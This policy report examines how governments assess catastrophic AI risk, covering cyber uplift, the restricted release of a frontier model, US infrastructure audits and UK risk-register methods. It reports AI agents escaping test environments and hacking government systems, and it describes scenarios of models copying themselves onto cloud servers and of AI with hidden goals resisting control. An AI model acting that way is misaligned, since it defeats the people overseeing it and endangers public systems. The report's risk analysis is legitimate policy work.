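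| Step | What analysts need to know | Where the data run out |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Who can use the model, including with a stolen copy or account | Developers hold most of the records, and nobody can count the users of a model that anyone can download |
| Intent | How many people want to cause mass harm and would choose this method | The evidence is mostly secret, and there are too few past cases to give a reliable rate |
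| Skill | How much the model improves their chance of success | Tests cover separate tasks, and volunteers differ from real attackers |
| Materials | Whether they could obtain the equipment and supplies | Many suppliers hold part of the picture, and failed attempts may go unnoticed |
| Defences | Whether anyone would stop the attack or limit the damage | Simulated networks often lack defenders, and a novel pathogen has no track record |

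Suppose 200 people worldwide seriously want to carry out a certain attack in a given year. Without AI, each has a 2 per cent chance of having the skill, a 10 per cent chance of obtaining the materials and a 20 per cent chance of getting past the defences. The expected number of successful attacks is 200 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.08 a year, or one every 12 or 13 years.

Now suppose that a new model triples the chance of having the skill, but only half of these people can use it. The average chance rises from 2 to 4 per cent. If the other steps stay the same, the expected number of attacks rises to 0.16 a year, so a threefold uplift in the laboratory doubles the national risk.

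The number of would-be attackers is the least certain figure in this example. If it could be anywhere from 20 to 2,000, the estimate ranges from 0.016 to 1.6 attacks a year. This hundredfold uncertainty is much larger than the effect of AI, but AI doubles the estimate whichever number is right. As in Del Castello and Willis's study of biological threats, the change is easier to estimate than the total.

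A model's test score is more informative about cyberattacks than about biological attacks, because a hacker needs few physical materials and the model can do much of the work itself. A successful break-in is still far from a national catastrophe. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, points out that cyberattacks have rarely had broad and lasting effects. Attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations, work within complicated secrecy rules and assemble enough experts.

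Tests such as AISI's mainly assess whether AI could make up for an attacker's shortage of experts. They reveal little about whether an attacker could predict how a power failure would spread from one region to another. A model might therefore cause a large rise in ordinary cybercrime well before it made a catastrophic attack much more likely. Attacks on the AI systems that infrastructure companies use are a separate problem.

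### Deciding what to do without a forecast

Because so much of this chain is unknown, RAND has proposed starting from the decisions a government might face instead of the probability of an attack. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) assumes that malicious people will use AI in cyberattacks, although nobody knows exactly when or with what abilities. It provides questions to help officials consider possible action in seven areas: private-sector engagement, diplomacy, law enforcement, finance, commerce, the military and intelligence.

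If a test shows that a new model can break into poorly defended company networks, officials could ask the developer to delay its release, warn allies, restrict exports, or look for signs that criminals already have something similar. These actions need different amounts of evidence. A warning to allies would do little harm if the test turned out to be misleading, but an export ban could cost a company a lot of money. Officials could decide beforehand what evidence each option would require, without having to settle on one estimate of the overall risk.

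A weakness of this approach is that good questions do not guarantee good answers. Hodgson and colleagues seem to recognise this, because they recommend giving the government more AI expertise and better access to the technology. They also recommend more war games, stronger critical infrastructure and careful use of AI in cyber defence. Most of these measures would be worthwhile under a wide range of forecasts.

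Better access may be the most urgent of them, as the European crisis exercises showed. Shamir and colleagues suggested using public funding and government contracts as leverage to get more information from developers.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic made a decision of this kind before any government did. It judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected organisations to find and repair flaws in their own software. The programme, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in usage credits for the model. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls this approach "differential access" and urges policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk.

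Anthropic relied on its own tests, but outsiders have been able to check some of its claims. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence and distinguished between finding software flaws and exploiting them, two abilities that Anthropic had announced together.

The evidence on exploitation is strong. Epoch AI combined about 15 sets of tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the scores came from the developers, but the AISI results were among those showing a large jump.

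The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142 per cent above the 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above it in May. The organisations had also begun spending far more on the search, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from a much better model and how much from the extra spending. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

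The maintainers of curl, a widely used piece of software, had already searched their code with several AI tools before Mythos Preview checked it, which allows a rough comparison. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated it as highly as elite human researchers. Both accounts could be right, since even a very good tool will find little in code that other good tools have already checked.

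Epoch AI concluded that companies would probably have to fix flaws much faster after a wide release to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. That supports Anthropic's decision to restrict release, but it is not an estimate of how many attacks the restriction prevented. The restriction also could not work for long, because other developers would reach the same level about seven months later even if they only kept to the earlier trend.

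### Early access and the June withdrawal

In early June, a U.S. executive order set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators could work together on software flaws, and called for a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models. Under the framework, the government could have access to a model for up to 30 days before its release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Just Security, a law and policy journal, noted that the order created no licensing system and could not lawfully have done so without support from an existing or new statute.

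Early access would give CAISI and other agencies time to test a model while they could still influence its release. But outsiders cannot see how the framework works. The administration reportedly finished it in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In November, The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it. Keeping some test results secret makes sense because they could show attackers which model to use, but the case for keeping the testing procedure secret is weaker.

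A few days after the order, the government used a much stronger power, export controls. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of its new Claude Mythos 5, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The Commerce Department then barred foreigners from Fable 5, a ban the Brennan Center (2026) called "chaotic". On 12 June Anthropic withdrew its two most powerful models from everyone, presumably because it could not reliably check each user's nationality. They returned on 1 July.

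No technical assessment behind the ban appears to be public. Officials may have found a way round the safeguards, received intelligence about foreign users, or had some other reason. CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the controls, but that does not show that its tests led to the decision. The commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the model had not seriously alarmed officials, and pointed instead to a long dispute between the administration and Anthropic over military uses of Claude.

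OpenAI's experience makes a purely personal quarrel between the government and Anthropic less likely. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under government pressure, it would initially offer GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted organisations. It added that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from OpenAI's case that the government was not singling out Anthropic. But a policy that covers several companies may still lack a sound risk assessment. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the government's approach as case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

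The secrecy prevents other developers from applying the reasons for the ban to their own models. If officials were responding to a particular failure in Fable 5's safeguards, developers would need to know what it was to check for it. If officials were responding to the model's general ability, developers would need to know what level of ability was too high. RANE warned that the restrictions could slow American companies and help Chinese competitors. Nobody outside government knows how large a danger officials believed they were preventing, so outsiders cannot judge whether it justified those risks.

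### Agents that left their test environments

By the autumn of 2026, events had shown that uplift studies were too narrow in assuming that a person intends to do harm and uses AI to do it. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In September, Nextgov/FCW reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website.

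These incidents provide evidence missing from the earlier assessments. AISI could not say how Mythos Preview would perform against real defences, but the agents in these incidents encountered real systems. The incidents also make it harder to describe AI escaping control as a thought exercise, as the 2024 catastrophic risk assessment did. They do not support the second half of that scenario, in which people are left powerless, because the developers were still able to investigate and report them.

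Analysts can use a control group to measure how much an AI model helps someone with a harmful aim, but not how often an agent does something harmful that nobody asked for. To measure that, they would need to know both the number of incidents and the number of test runs. Three escapes in a thousand runs would suggest a serious fault in the agents or their containment, while three in a billion might be closer to a rare accident. Analysts would also need to adjust the rate if developers had deliberately given the agents unusually dangerous tasks.

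Developers hold most of the information needed to calculate such a rate, and governments have had to rely largely on their voluntary disclosures. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, called these disclosures insufficient and argued for mandatory incident reporting, with the power to investigate serious cases. Arnold also wanted governments to see more of how companies use their models internally. That would matter even if governments tested every public release, because an agent can cause damage while its developer is still testing it.

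The European Union may get a fuller account first. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as December 2026. The Commission had reportedly already asked them how they test and contain their models. However, some lawyers think the research exemption in the EU's AI law covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

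## Assessing AI in critical infrastructure

AI can also cause harm when the companies that run water, power or banking rely on it and it fails or somebody tampers with it. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the agencies responsible for each critical infrastructure sector to assess how using AI might expose the sector to critical failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks, and to consider how to reduce those risks, according to WaterISAC's *White House Issues Executive Order on Safe and Responsible Use of AI*, a notice to water utilities. The agencies' first reports were due at DHS within 90 days, by 29 January 2024, and further reports were due every year after that.

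Nine agencies had to cover all 16 sectors. Elections, which are officially part of the government facilities sector, got a separate report, bringing the total to 17 reports. CISA, which coordinated the work, held a workshop and wrote a template in November 2023 but did not issue its list of risk categories until December, at least a month into the 90 days.

### Three ways AI could do damage

GAO describes CISA's three categories. The examples here are invented.

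- *Attacks using AI.* Criminals or a hostile state use AI to plan, automate or expand an attack. For instance, a criminal might imitate a manager's voice and persuade a technician at a water utility to hand over a password.
- *Attacks targeting AI systems.* Somebody manipulates an AI system that supports infrastructure. An attacker might feed false readings to a program that forecasts demand for electricity, so that the grid operator schedules too few power stations for a hot afternoon.
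- *Failures in AI design and implementation.* An AI system malfunctions without any attacker. A bank's fraud detector that learned from ordinary shopping might block thousands of genuine payments after a hurricane, when people suddenly start buying generators and hotel rooms.

A water utility that has never bought an AI product is still exposed to attacks that use AI. But the 2023 order was about the use of AI in each sector, and CISA officials told GAO that they had concentrated on finding uses of AI and their risks. An assessment that starts with uses of AI can easily overlook such a utility.

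It can also overlook AI agents that escape from a developer's test environment, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did. If such an agent broke into a power company, the cause would be a design failure in a product the company might never have used. A sector agency that listed only its own sector's uses of AI would miss this risk.

### The audit of December 2024

GAO checked the 17 assessments against six activities that it had drawn from federal guidance on risk. It passed an assessment in full if it contained every element of an activity, and in part if it contained at least one. GAO's results were:

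| Activity | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Identify potential risks, with threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Identify measures to reduce the risks | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Match the measures to the risks | 0 | 7 | 10 |

GAO did not identify which sector each assessment covered, because the assessments may contain sensitive information. Outsiders therefore cannot tell, for example, whether the agency responsible for power did better than the one responsible for water.

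The agencies found more than 150 beneficial uses of AI and reported that their sectors had mostly adopted it for work that was already partly automated. They suggested measures including backup systems, checks on training data, and "kill switches" for compromised systems, but often failed to connect these measures to the dangers. One assessment described the risks of using AI to run networks, then stated that multiple strategies existed for keeping networks reliable but named none of them.

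None of the 17 assessments contained all four elements of a risk. Only one gave likelihoods, and none combined likelihood with impact to measure the level of risk.

GAO defined "likelihood" in two ways, which would have caused trouble for an agency that tried to estimate it. The term meant the probability that a threat could exploit a weakness when GAO checked whether an assessment identified risks, but the probability that the harmful event would happen when GAO checked the level of risk. For the water plant in the earlier example, with a 10 per cent chance of an attack and a 30 per cent chance that an attack would succeed, the likelihood is 30 per cent under the first definition and 3 per cent under the second.

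The definition of impact also fits AI poorly. It covers harm from the unauthorised disclosure, modification or destruction of information, or from losing information or access to a system. That suits a computer break-in but not a fraud detector that blocks genuine payments, since nobody has broken in and the system is still running.

### Why nobody could rank the measures

Suppose a power company can afford only one of two measures, each of which would halve the chance of a particular AI failure. Failure A would cost $500 million and failure B $50 million. If the yearly chance is 0.1 per cent for A and 5 per cent for B, the measure against A saves an average of $250,000 a year and the measure against B saves $1.25 million. But if the chance of A is 2 per cent, the measure against A saves an average of $5 million a year and is the better choice.

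DHS had 17 assessments, and nearly all of them included sensible precautions. But they assessed each failure only by the harm it would cause, so DHS could not use them to work out which precautions to pay for first.

GAO also says the agencies failed to match measures to risks partly because the risk levels were missing. This is less convincing, because the agencies could have done this without risk levels. An engineer can explain that a manual override protects against a faulty controller without knowing how often controllers fail.

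The agencies gave GAO other explanations, saying that 90 days was too short. Most added that AI was changing quickly and that they had little data on its uses and risks. Most had also followed the DHS guidance, which did not cover likelihood, the level of risk or how to match measures to risks.

The results suggest that the guidance mattered most. Nearly every agency did well on the method, the uses of AI and the measures, which all had sections in CISA's template, but the agencies did badly on what the guidance left out. With more time, they might only have written longer lists without filling those gaps. GAO made one recommendation, that DHS fix the guidance and send it to every sector agency.

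### Whether it was fair to ask for likelihoods

Better guidance can't supply missing data. CISA officials warned GAO that there might continue to be few past cases to learn from, and any likelihood estimate for a rare AI disaster could be impossible to defend. GAO checked whether an assessment included a likelihood, but not whether the evidence supported it. An agency that guessed "medium" for every risk might have passed. That would have been worse than leaving the likelihood out, because a budget officer could have mistaken the guess for analysis.

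Still, GAO was partly right, because some of these likelihoods are much easier to estimate than others. A bank can count how often its fraud detector blocks genuine payments, and a utility can record how often its staff overrule an AI controller. These records give a fair idea of how likely common malfunctions are, but not of how likely a rare one is to occur everywhere at once. Testers can measure how often tampering with an AI system works, but not how often somebody will try it. Both figures are hard to get for attacks that use AI. GAO could reasonably have insisted on likelihoods for common malfunctions and accepted something less for the other risks.

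One substitute is to work backwards from the decision. In the power company's case, the measure against failure A is the better purchase whenever A is more than a tenth as likely as B. Engineers who could never defend a figure of 0.1 per cent may still agree on whether A passes that threshold. The same reasoning works for a single measure. Manual controls that cost $1 million a year and would prevent a $200 million loss are worth having if the failure would otherwise happen more often than once in 200 years.

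Agencies could also assume that an AI system has started giving wrong answers and ask companies what would happen next:

- How soon would the staff notice?
- Could they run the service by hand, and for how long?
- How many other companies use the same product?

A water utility whose staff can return to manual control within an hour is in much less danger than one whose last experienced operators have retired. An inspector could check the first two answers by watching a drill, but nobody can check a guessed probability that way. The answers would not show whether a failure was likely, so an agency that relied on them alone could spend too much on unlikely dangers. Calculating the break-even point for each measure would limit such overspending.

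### How failures spread from one sector to another

The most serious failures may not fit in any one sector's report. A forecasting error at a power company could spread like this:

1. On a very hot day, an AI program underestimates the demand for electricity, and the grid operator has to cut off several districts.
2. Water pumps switch to diesel generators, and mobile phone masts switch to batteries that last a few hours.
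3. When the batteries run out, petrol stations can't process card payments or order more fuel.
4. The generators run dry, and water pressure falls in homes and hospitals.

Each sector agency could correctly describe its own part of a failure that spans several sectors and still miss the disaster. The water agency would report that the pumps have generators, and the energy agency would report a short power cut, but each would assume that the other sectors were working normally.

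Adding up the sectors' reports does not solve the problem, especially if several sectors depend on the same AI product. Suppose power, water and banking each report a 1 per cent yearly chance of an AI failure that costs $100 million. Their expected losses add up to $3 million a year. This total is about right if the three use different products that fail independently, because the chance of all three failing in the same year is then only one in a million.

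Suppose all three sectors use the same product, and one fault would stop them all at once. The loss might be $5 billion, because each sector's emergency plans rely on the other two. With the same 1 per cent chance, the expected loss is $50 million a year, almost 17 times the total from the reports. Yet the three reports could be identical whether or not the sectors share a product.

The U.S. government has long had trouble seeing such connections, partly because it began by listing important sites. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the national database of assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and included petting zoos. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York City entered subway stations individually. Several states later said they lacked the expertise to model what would happen if a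 complex system failed.

CISA has since defined 55 "national critical functions", services the country cannot do without, and uses them to study how one system depends on another. This is a better starting point for AI, because a popular AI model could support a dozen of those functions without appearing on any sector's list of assets.

NSM-22, the 2024 memorandum that put CISA in charge of assessing cross-sector risks, also told it to identify "systemically important entities", organisations whose failure could cause cascading harm across the country. The list is private, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA in the Driver's Seat Over Critical Infrastructure*. A company whose AI runs in many utilities might belong on the list, but outsiders cannot check whether it is included.

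CISA reviewed the 2024 AI assessments together, and DHS used the results in safety guidelines in April 2024. The review covered common uses of AI and patterns in how sectors were adopting it. It could not have produced a figure for the combined risk because only one of the assessments included likelihoods.

### What happened to the assessments

In August 2024 CISA issued a new template, which asked agencies to describe risks that cross sectors, match measures to uses of AI, and express risks as percentages or rankings. GAO found that the template still did not fully address likelihood or the level of risk. DHS agreed and promised further guidance by 31 March 2025, two months after the second round of assessments was due. Agencies would therefore have had to finish that round without the guidance.

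President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in CounselStack's copy of the U.S. Code. This ended the agencies' duty to carry out the second round of assessments, which was due by the end of that month. It is unclear whether they completed it.

The two-year cycle under NSM-22 had a separate legal basis and remained in place for a few more weeks. The memorandum also required DHS to produce a national infrastructure risk management plan by the end of April 2025 and then every two years, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025), which Trump signed on 18 March 2025, put NSM-22 under review and gave officials 180 days, until mid-September, to recommend changes.

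DHS has treated the memorandum as paused, although the order does not itself suspend it. In July 2026, ten months after the deadline, the review was still unfinished. According to GAO, the audit's recommendation was still open, and the expected completion date had slipped by two years, to 31 March 2027. It is unclear whether DHS issued the national plan. NSM-22's status may have changed since then, because the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) announced a new infrastructure effort in late November.

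The pause is odd because a 2021 statute also requires sector agencies to assess the risks to their sectors, and an executive order cannot cancel a statute. GAO still checks whether agencies comply with that law. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (November 2026) examined cybersecurity in food and agriculture, where a 2021 attack on one meat company had shut some of the world's largest slaughterhouses and caused shortages in several countries. The two agencies responsible had met most of the law's requirements but fell short on information sharing and emergency preparedness, which they blamed on a lack of money and staff.

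Agencies can evidently do some of this work without NSM-22, and some may have studied AI in their own sectors during 2025 and 2026. But CISA would find it hard to combine studies that use different methods and definitions, and the common template was meant to make that easier.

#### The planned risk register

The March 2025 order also called for a National Risk Register, which would quantify "natural and malign risks" to infrastructure and help set federal budget priorities. The register was due in mid-November 2025, but the national resilience strategy of June 2026 still described it as something to be implemented. The strategy said risk estimates should come from realistic assessments instead of "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios", in the words of the White House.

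Both phrases could lead officials to exclude AI risks. A malfunctioning AI controller is neither natural nor malign, so a literal reading would leave out all of CISA's third category, design and implementation failures. Because no AI catastrophe has happened yet, officials could also call any scenario for one speculative. The strategy is right that fanciful scenarios waste money, but it doesn't explain how to distinguish them from scenarios that are merely new.

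#### More attention to attacks than to malfunctions

The Trump administration has done more about attacks that use AI. In July 2026 it announced a group, called for in Trump's June executive order, to share information about software flaws. Officials were worried about banks, hospitals and energy networks, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The same month DHS launched a set of councils called ANCHOR-CI, which ended more than a year without a formal framework for government and industry to work together on infrastructure cybersecurity, according to FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026).

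CyberScoop reported that some of the new councils will deal with emerging threats that cross sectors. They could be a good place to find out which companies depend on the same AI products, since competitors may be more willing to discuss this in private. However, sharing information about software flaws does little about an AI system that makes bad decisions when nobody has attacked it.

That gap may be growing. The June order also aims to spread AI security tools across government and critical infrastructure, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy*. These tools may well stop attacks, but each is another AI system that could malfunction or that an attacker could manipulate. The 2024 assessments are a poor guide to that danger because the agencies that wrote them expected AI to take on more complex infrastructure work only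 in the future.

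## How the United Kingdom assesses the same risks

The United Kingdom regularly scores very different dangers on a common scale, which the United States has done only intermittently. The full results, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), are classified. The public version is the National Risk Register. The UK Government published the latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July 2026. It covers 87 risks and eight linked scenarios, from heatwaves to chemical attacks, but leaves out some highly sensitive material.

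The Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across government, runs the process, but other departments score most of the risks. Each risk belongs to the department that handles the subject day to day. That department estimates the likelihood and impact, and panels of experts with independent chairs then review the work, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026).

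This arrangement relies on people who know the subject, but it also gives them a reason to pick a scenario their department can cope with. A possible example is the 2020 influenza scenario, which, according to *UK risk register digest* in Professional Security magazine, reflected what was reasonable for the National Health Service to plan for.

### How officials score a scenario

For each risk, the department writes a reasonable worst-case scenario and scores it from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) explains that likelihood is assessed over the next two years for attacks and the next five for all other risks, because malicious threats change faster.

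The same score therefore means different things for a flood and a cyberattack. The last two columns below convert each band into a yearly chance, assuming the chance stays constant.

| Likelihood score | Chance over the whole period | Yearly chance, accidents and natural hazards | Yearly chance, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Under 0.04% | Under 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
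| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1–5.6% | 2.5–13% |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 5.6% | Over 13% |

Suppose a flood and an attack each have a 2 per cent chance of happening in any year. The flood has a 9.6 per cent chance over five years and scores 4, while the attack has a 4 per cent chance over two years and scores 3. A reader who compared them on the grid would wrongly conclude that the flood was more likely.

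Impact covers harm to human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. The most severe consequences determine the score. A cyberattack on a water company, for example, rates as "moderate", which means up to 200 deaths and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. The same article reports that the register describes the attack's likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent as "highly unlikely". The government's guide describes the same band as "high" for a pandemic, so the percentages are safer to rely on than the labels.

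Officials plot the impact and likelihood scores on a grid. An older Cabinet Office method document, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence, explains how to use it. Risks that are both likely and severe usually need their own plans. For risks with a limited or moderate impact, general plans for common consequences, such as a loss of power, should be enough. Whether severe but less likely risks need their own plans is a matter of judgement, and most catastrophes from new technologies would fall into this group.

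The impact scale also stops at 5, so an event that killed most of the population would score 5, the same as a pandemic or a major failure of the drinking water supply. Unlike American law, the grid does not distinguish a catastrophic incident from a global catastrophe or human extinction.

### The two-year horizon and the 1-in-100,000 floor

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) states that the NSRA excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. Both limits appear in the older method document, but the two-year limit is now out of date and the likelihood limit never applied to every risk.

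The document requires a credible possibility that the event will happen within two years. This generally means evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. For an attack, officials may instead show that somebody has the intent and ability to carry it out and that the country is vulnerable. In one place the document gives the minimum chance as 0.00001 per cent, which is a hundred times lower than the correct figure of 0.001 per cent.

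The government has since extended the horizon for accidents and natural hazards to five years. In a written answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Climate Change* (2025), the minister Dan Jarvis described the register as covering events likely in the next two to five years. It is unclear whether the floor still applies, because the 2026 guide does not mention it.

Even a five-year horizon is short for a new technology, and the horizon for attacks is still only two years. An AI-assisted biological attack that became feasible in 2030 would fall outside a 2026 assessment, although some defences against it could take more than four years to build. The first NSRA looked 20 years ahead, according to the UK Government's *Fact Sheet 2*. Lord Clement-Jones, who sat on a parliamentary committee that examined the system, complained in January 2023 that it was "completely deficient" at planning for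 long-term risks, as Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023) records. He also thought it was biased against unlikely but severe events.

The floor rules out a 3,000-metre asteroid but not a supereruption. It might not rule out an AI catastrophe either, because the lowest estimate from the 2022 forecasting tournament, 0.01 per cent by 2030, is equivalent to slightly more than 1 in 100,000 a year.

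The method document gives two other grounds for exclusion that matter more for new technologies. Officials can exclude a risk if there is too little evidence to assess it, which could cover almost any AI catastrophe. They can also exclude a risk if its impact resembles that of a more likely one. An engineered pandemic could be excluded for this reason because a natural pandemic is more likely and would put similar demands on hospitals. That makes sense for planning hospital beds but not for prevention, since laboratory security does not stop a virus from jumping from animals to people. Officials keep the excluded risks under review.

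### Why AI is a "chronic" risk

The register covers *acute* risks, which are distinct events that need an emergency response. *Chronic* risks are continuing problems that gradually damage the economy, security or way of life. Under the older method, departments could score a chronic risk by describing how much worse it might become over a set period. With the 2023 register, the government moved chronic risks, including AI, into a separate process.

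That process produced the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* in July 2025. It describes 26 risks in words and does not score them. Engineering biology is one of them, although pandemics and biological attacks remain in the register as acute risks.

The AI entry covers biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, job losses and help for attackers. A diagram links AI to two acute risks: cyberattacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The entry does not discuss people losing control of AI systems. It was written in 2025, and the government plans to publish a new analysis before the end of the current Parliament, which could last until 2029.

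The government argues that chronic risks need a separate process because they are too persistent and too entangled with other problems for the usual probability scores to work well. AI fits much of this description. Willis and colleagues also saw it mainly as making other dangers worse. A hospital that loses power in a cyberattack needs the same generators whether or not the attackers used AI. Under the 2026 guide, departments must show how chronic risks affect the acute ones they own. If AI makes cyberattacks easier, the department responsible can raise the score for cyberattacks without a separate AI entry.

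The counterargument is that some AI emergencies could begin suddenly. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased AI model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Officials could work out now who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether anyone has the legal power to make the cloud company shut the model down. An ordinary cyberattack scenario might never raise these questions, because it assumes there are human attackers to identify and deter.

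Whether a risk is labelled acute or chronic also affects who must act on it. A department must write a worst-case scenario for each acute risk and plan for it, while chronic risks come with examples of possible measures, which may not be current policy.

The case against seems stronger, mainly because the government can treat AI as both a chronic and an acute risk. It already treats climate change as chronic and floods as acute, and it could add an acute scenario in which an AI system escapes its operators' control. Real events can prompt such additions, as when the worldwide IT outage of July 2024 informed a new risk in the 2026 register called "digital resilience failure". The AI agents that got out of their developers' test environments in 2026 could justify another addition.

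### The influenza plan and COVID-19

An influenza pandemic was the top risk on the register from 2008 to 2020, according to Mengesha and colleagues. But when COVID-19 arrived, the government had not prepared for a disease that people could pass on without symptoms.

The score was about right, but planners had the wrong details, and those details determine what a government needs. Asking visibly ill people to stay at home may stop much of a disease's spread if only they transmit it, but if people who feel well also spread it, the government needs mass testing and contact tracing.

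In January 2021 the Cabinet Office commissioned an outside review of the NSRA's methods. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which sets out the review's lessons, recommends using scenarios to explore uncertainty. The reviewers also wanted the government to prepare for a wider range of scenarios and pay more attention to how risks depend on one another, according to Mengesha and colleagues. A House of Lords committee was harsher, finding the system "not rigorous enough to justify the confidence placed in it", according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber attacks and severe space weather among extreme risks faced by UK*.

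The COVID-19 Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It recommended assessing a range of scenarios for each kind of risk instead of a single reasonable worst case.

One scenario is not enough, because outbreaks with the same death toll can require different preparations. Suppose one disease infects half the population and kills 1 per cent of those infected, while another infects 1 per cent and kills half of them. Each kills one person in 200. The first would leave schools, shops and power stations short of staff, so employers would need plans for mass absence. The second would require isolation wards and fast contact tracing.

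The 2023 register replaced influenza with a generic pandemic, and the 2026 edition gives priority to "disease X", an unknown pathogen that makes up to half the population ill. The Cabinet Office says planning now includes all five routes by which diseases spread. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025) is more detailed and gives a worst case for each health hazard, including a new coronavirus. The government has also held Exercise PEGASUS, its largest pandemic exercise so far, and a report on it is due this winter.

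However, disease X is still one scenario with one infection rate. The Cabinet Office is reviewing whether to use several scenarios for each risk, and any changes will start in 2027, six years after it commissioned the Academy's review.

Combinations of emergencies are another weakness. Departments list related risks, such as a fuel shortage during heavy snow, but the older method did not score risks that happen together. In November 2026 the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* criticised plans that deal with emergencies one at a time rather than with several that occur together or trigger each other. An AI fault in a product that power, water and banking all use would be that kind of emergency. The committee's announcement, *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), calls for regular stress tests across sectors.

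### Five futures for AI

British officials already use several scenarios to think about AI policy. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, describes five possible futures. The office worked on them with the technology department and the AI Security Institute.

The scenarios update a 2023 set that more than 70 experts helped create. For that set, the researchers chose five major uncertainties, such as how fast AI would improve and how widely people would use it, and defined two extremes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They removed those that made little sense, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The new edition has six uncertainties because it separates job losses from the use of AI.

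| Scenario | AI's abilities by 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Adoption is limited, and defences contain most harm |
| Open Frontier | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Models that anyone can download nearly match the best, and attackers generally outpace defenders |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | People stay involved in most work, and allies agree safety standards |
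| Transformation Economy | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | AI is generally safe but displaces many workers, and most of the profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI systems with hidden goals resist control and gain power over critical systems |

The first two scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, are the most useful pair for security planners. AI is about equally capable in both, but Open Frontier is much more dangerous because more people can obtain the best models. A rule that made developers restrict access to their models might work well in Slow Burn but fail in Open Frontier. Officials can test a policy this way without knowing which future is more likely. The scenarios assume that the British government does nothing new so that such tests are possible.

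The Government Office for Science does not say how likely each scenario is, and the experts' vote does not show this either, because they chose scenarios for variety. The least dramatic scenarios may already be out of date. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI is still poor at producing new insights in 2030, but by late 2026 it was proving new mathematical theorems.

Take-Off is a notable scenario for a government to publish. The American assessment of 2024 described loss of control as a thought exercise, but the Government Office for Science warns that AI could cause "potentially even existential harms" if governments do not intervene. Mengesha and colleagues point out, however, that the scenarios explore possible worlds and do not focus on what a government would have to do. Take-Off, for example, describes AI systems that have gained control of critical services, but not who should try to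 disconnect them.

### Testing 23 response capabilities

The National Capabilities Assessment is an internal review of whether the government could cope with the reasonable worst cases in its planning assumptions. The 2026 edition covered 23 response capabilities, and for the first time a dedicated team challenged the findings. A parallel assessment of local preparedness has covered evacuation, flood response, telecoms failures and cyberattacks.

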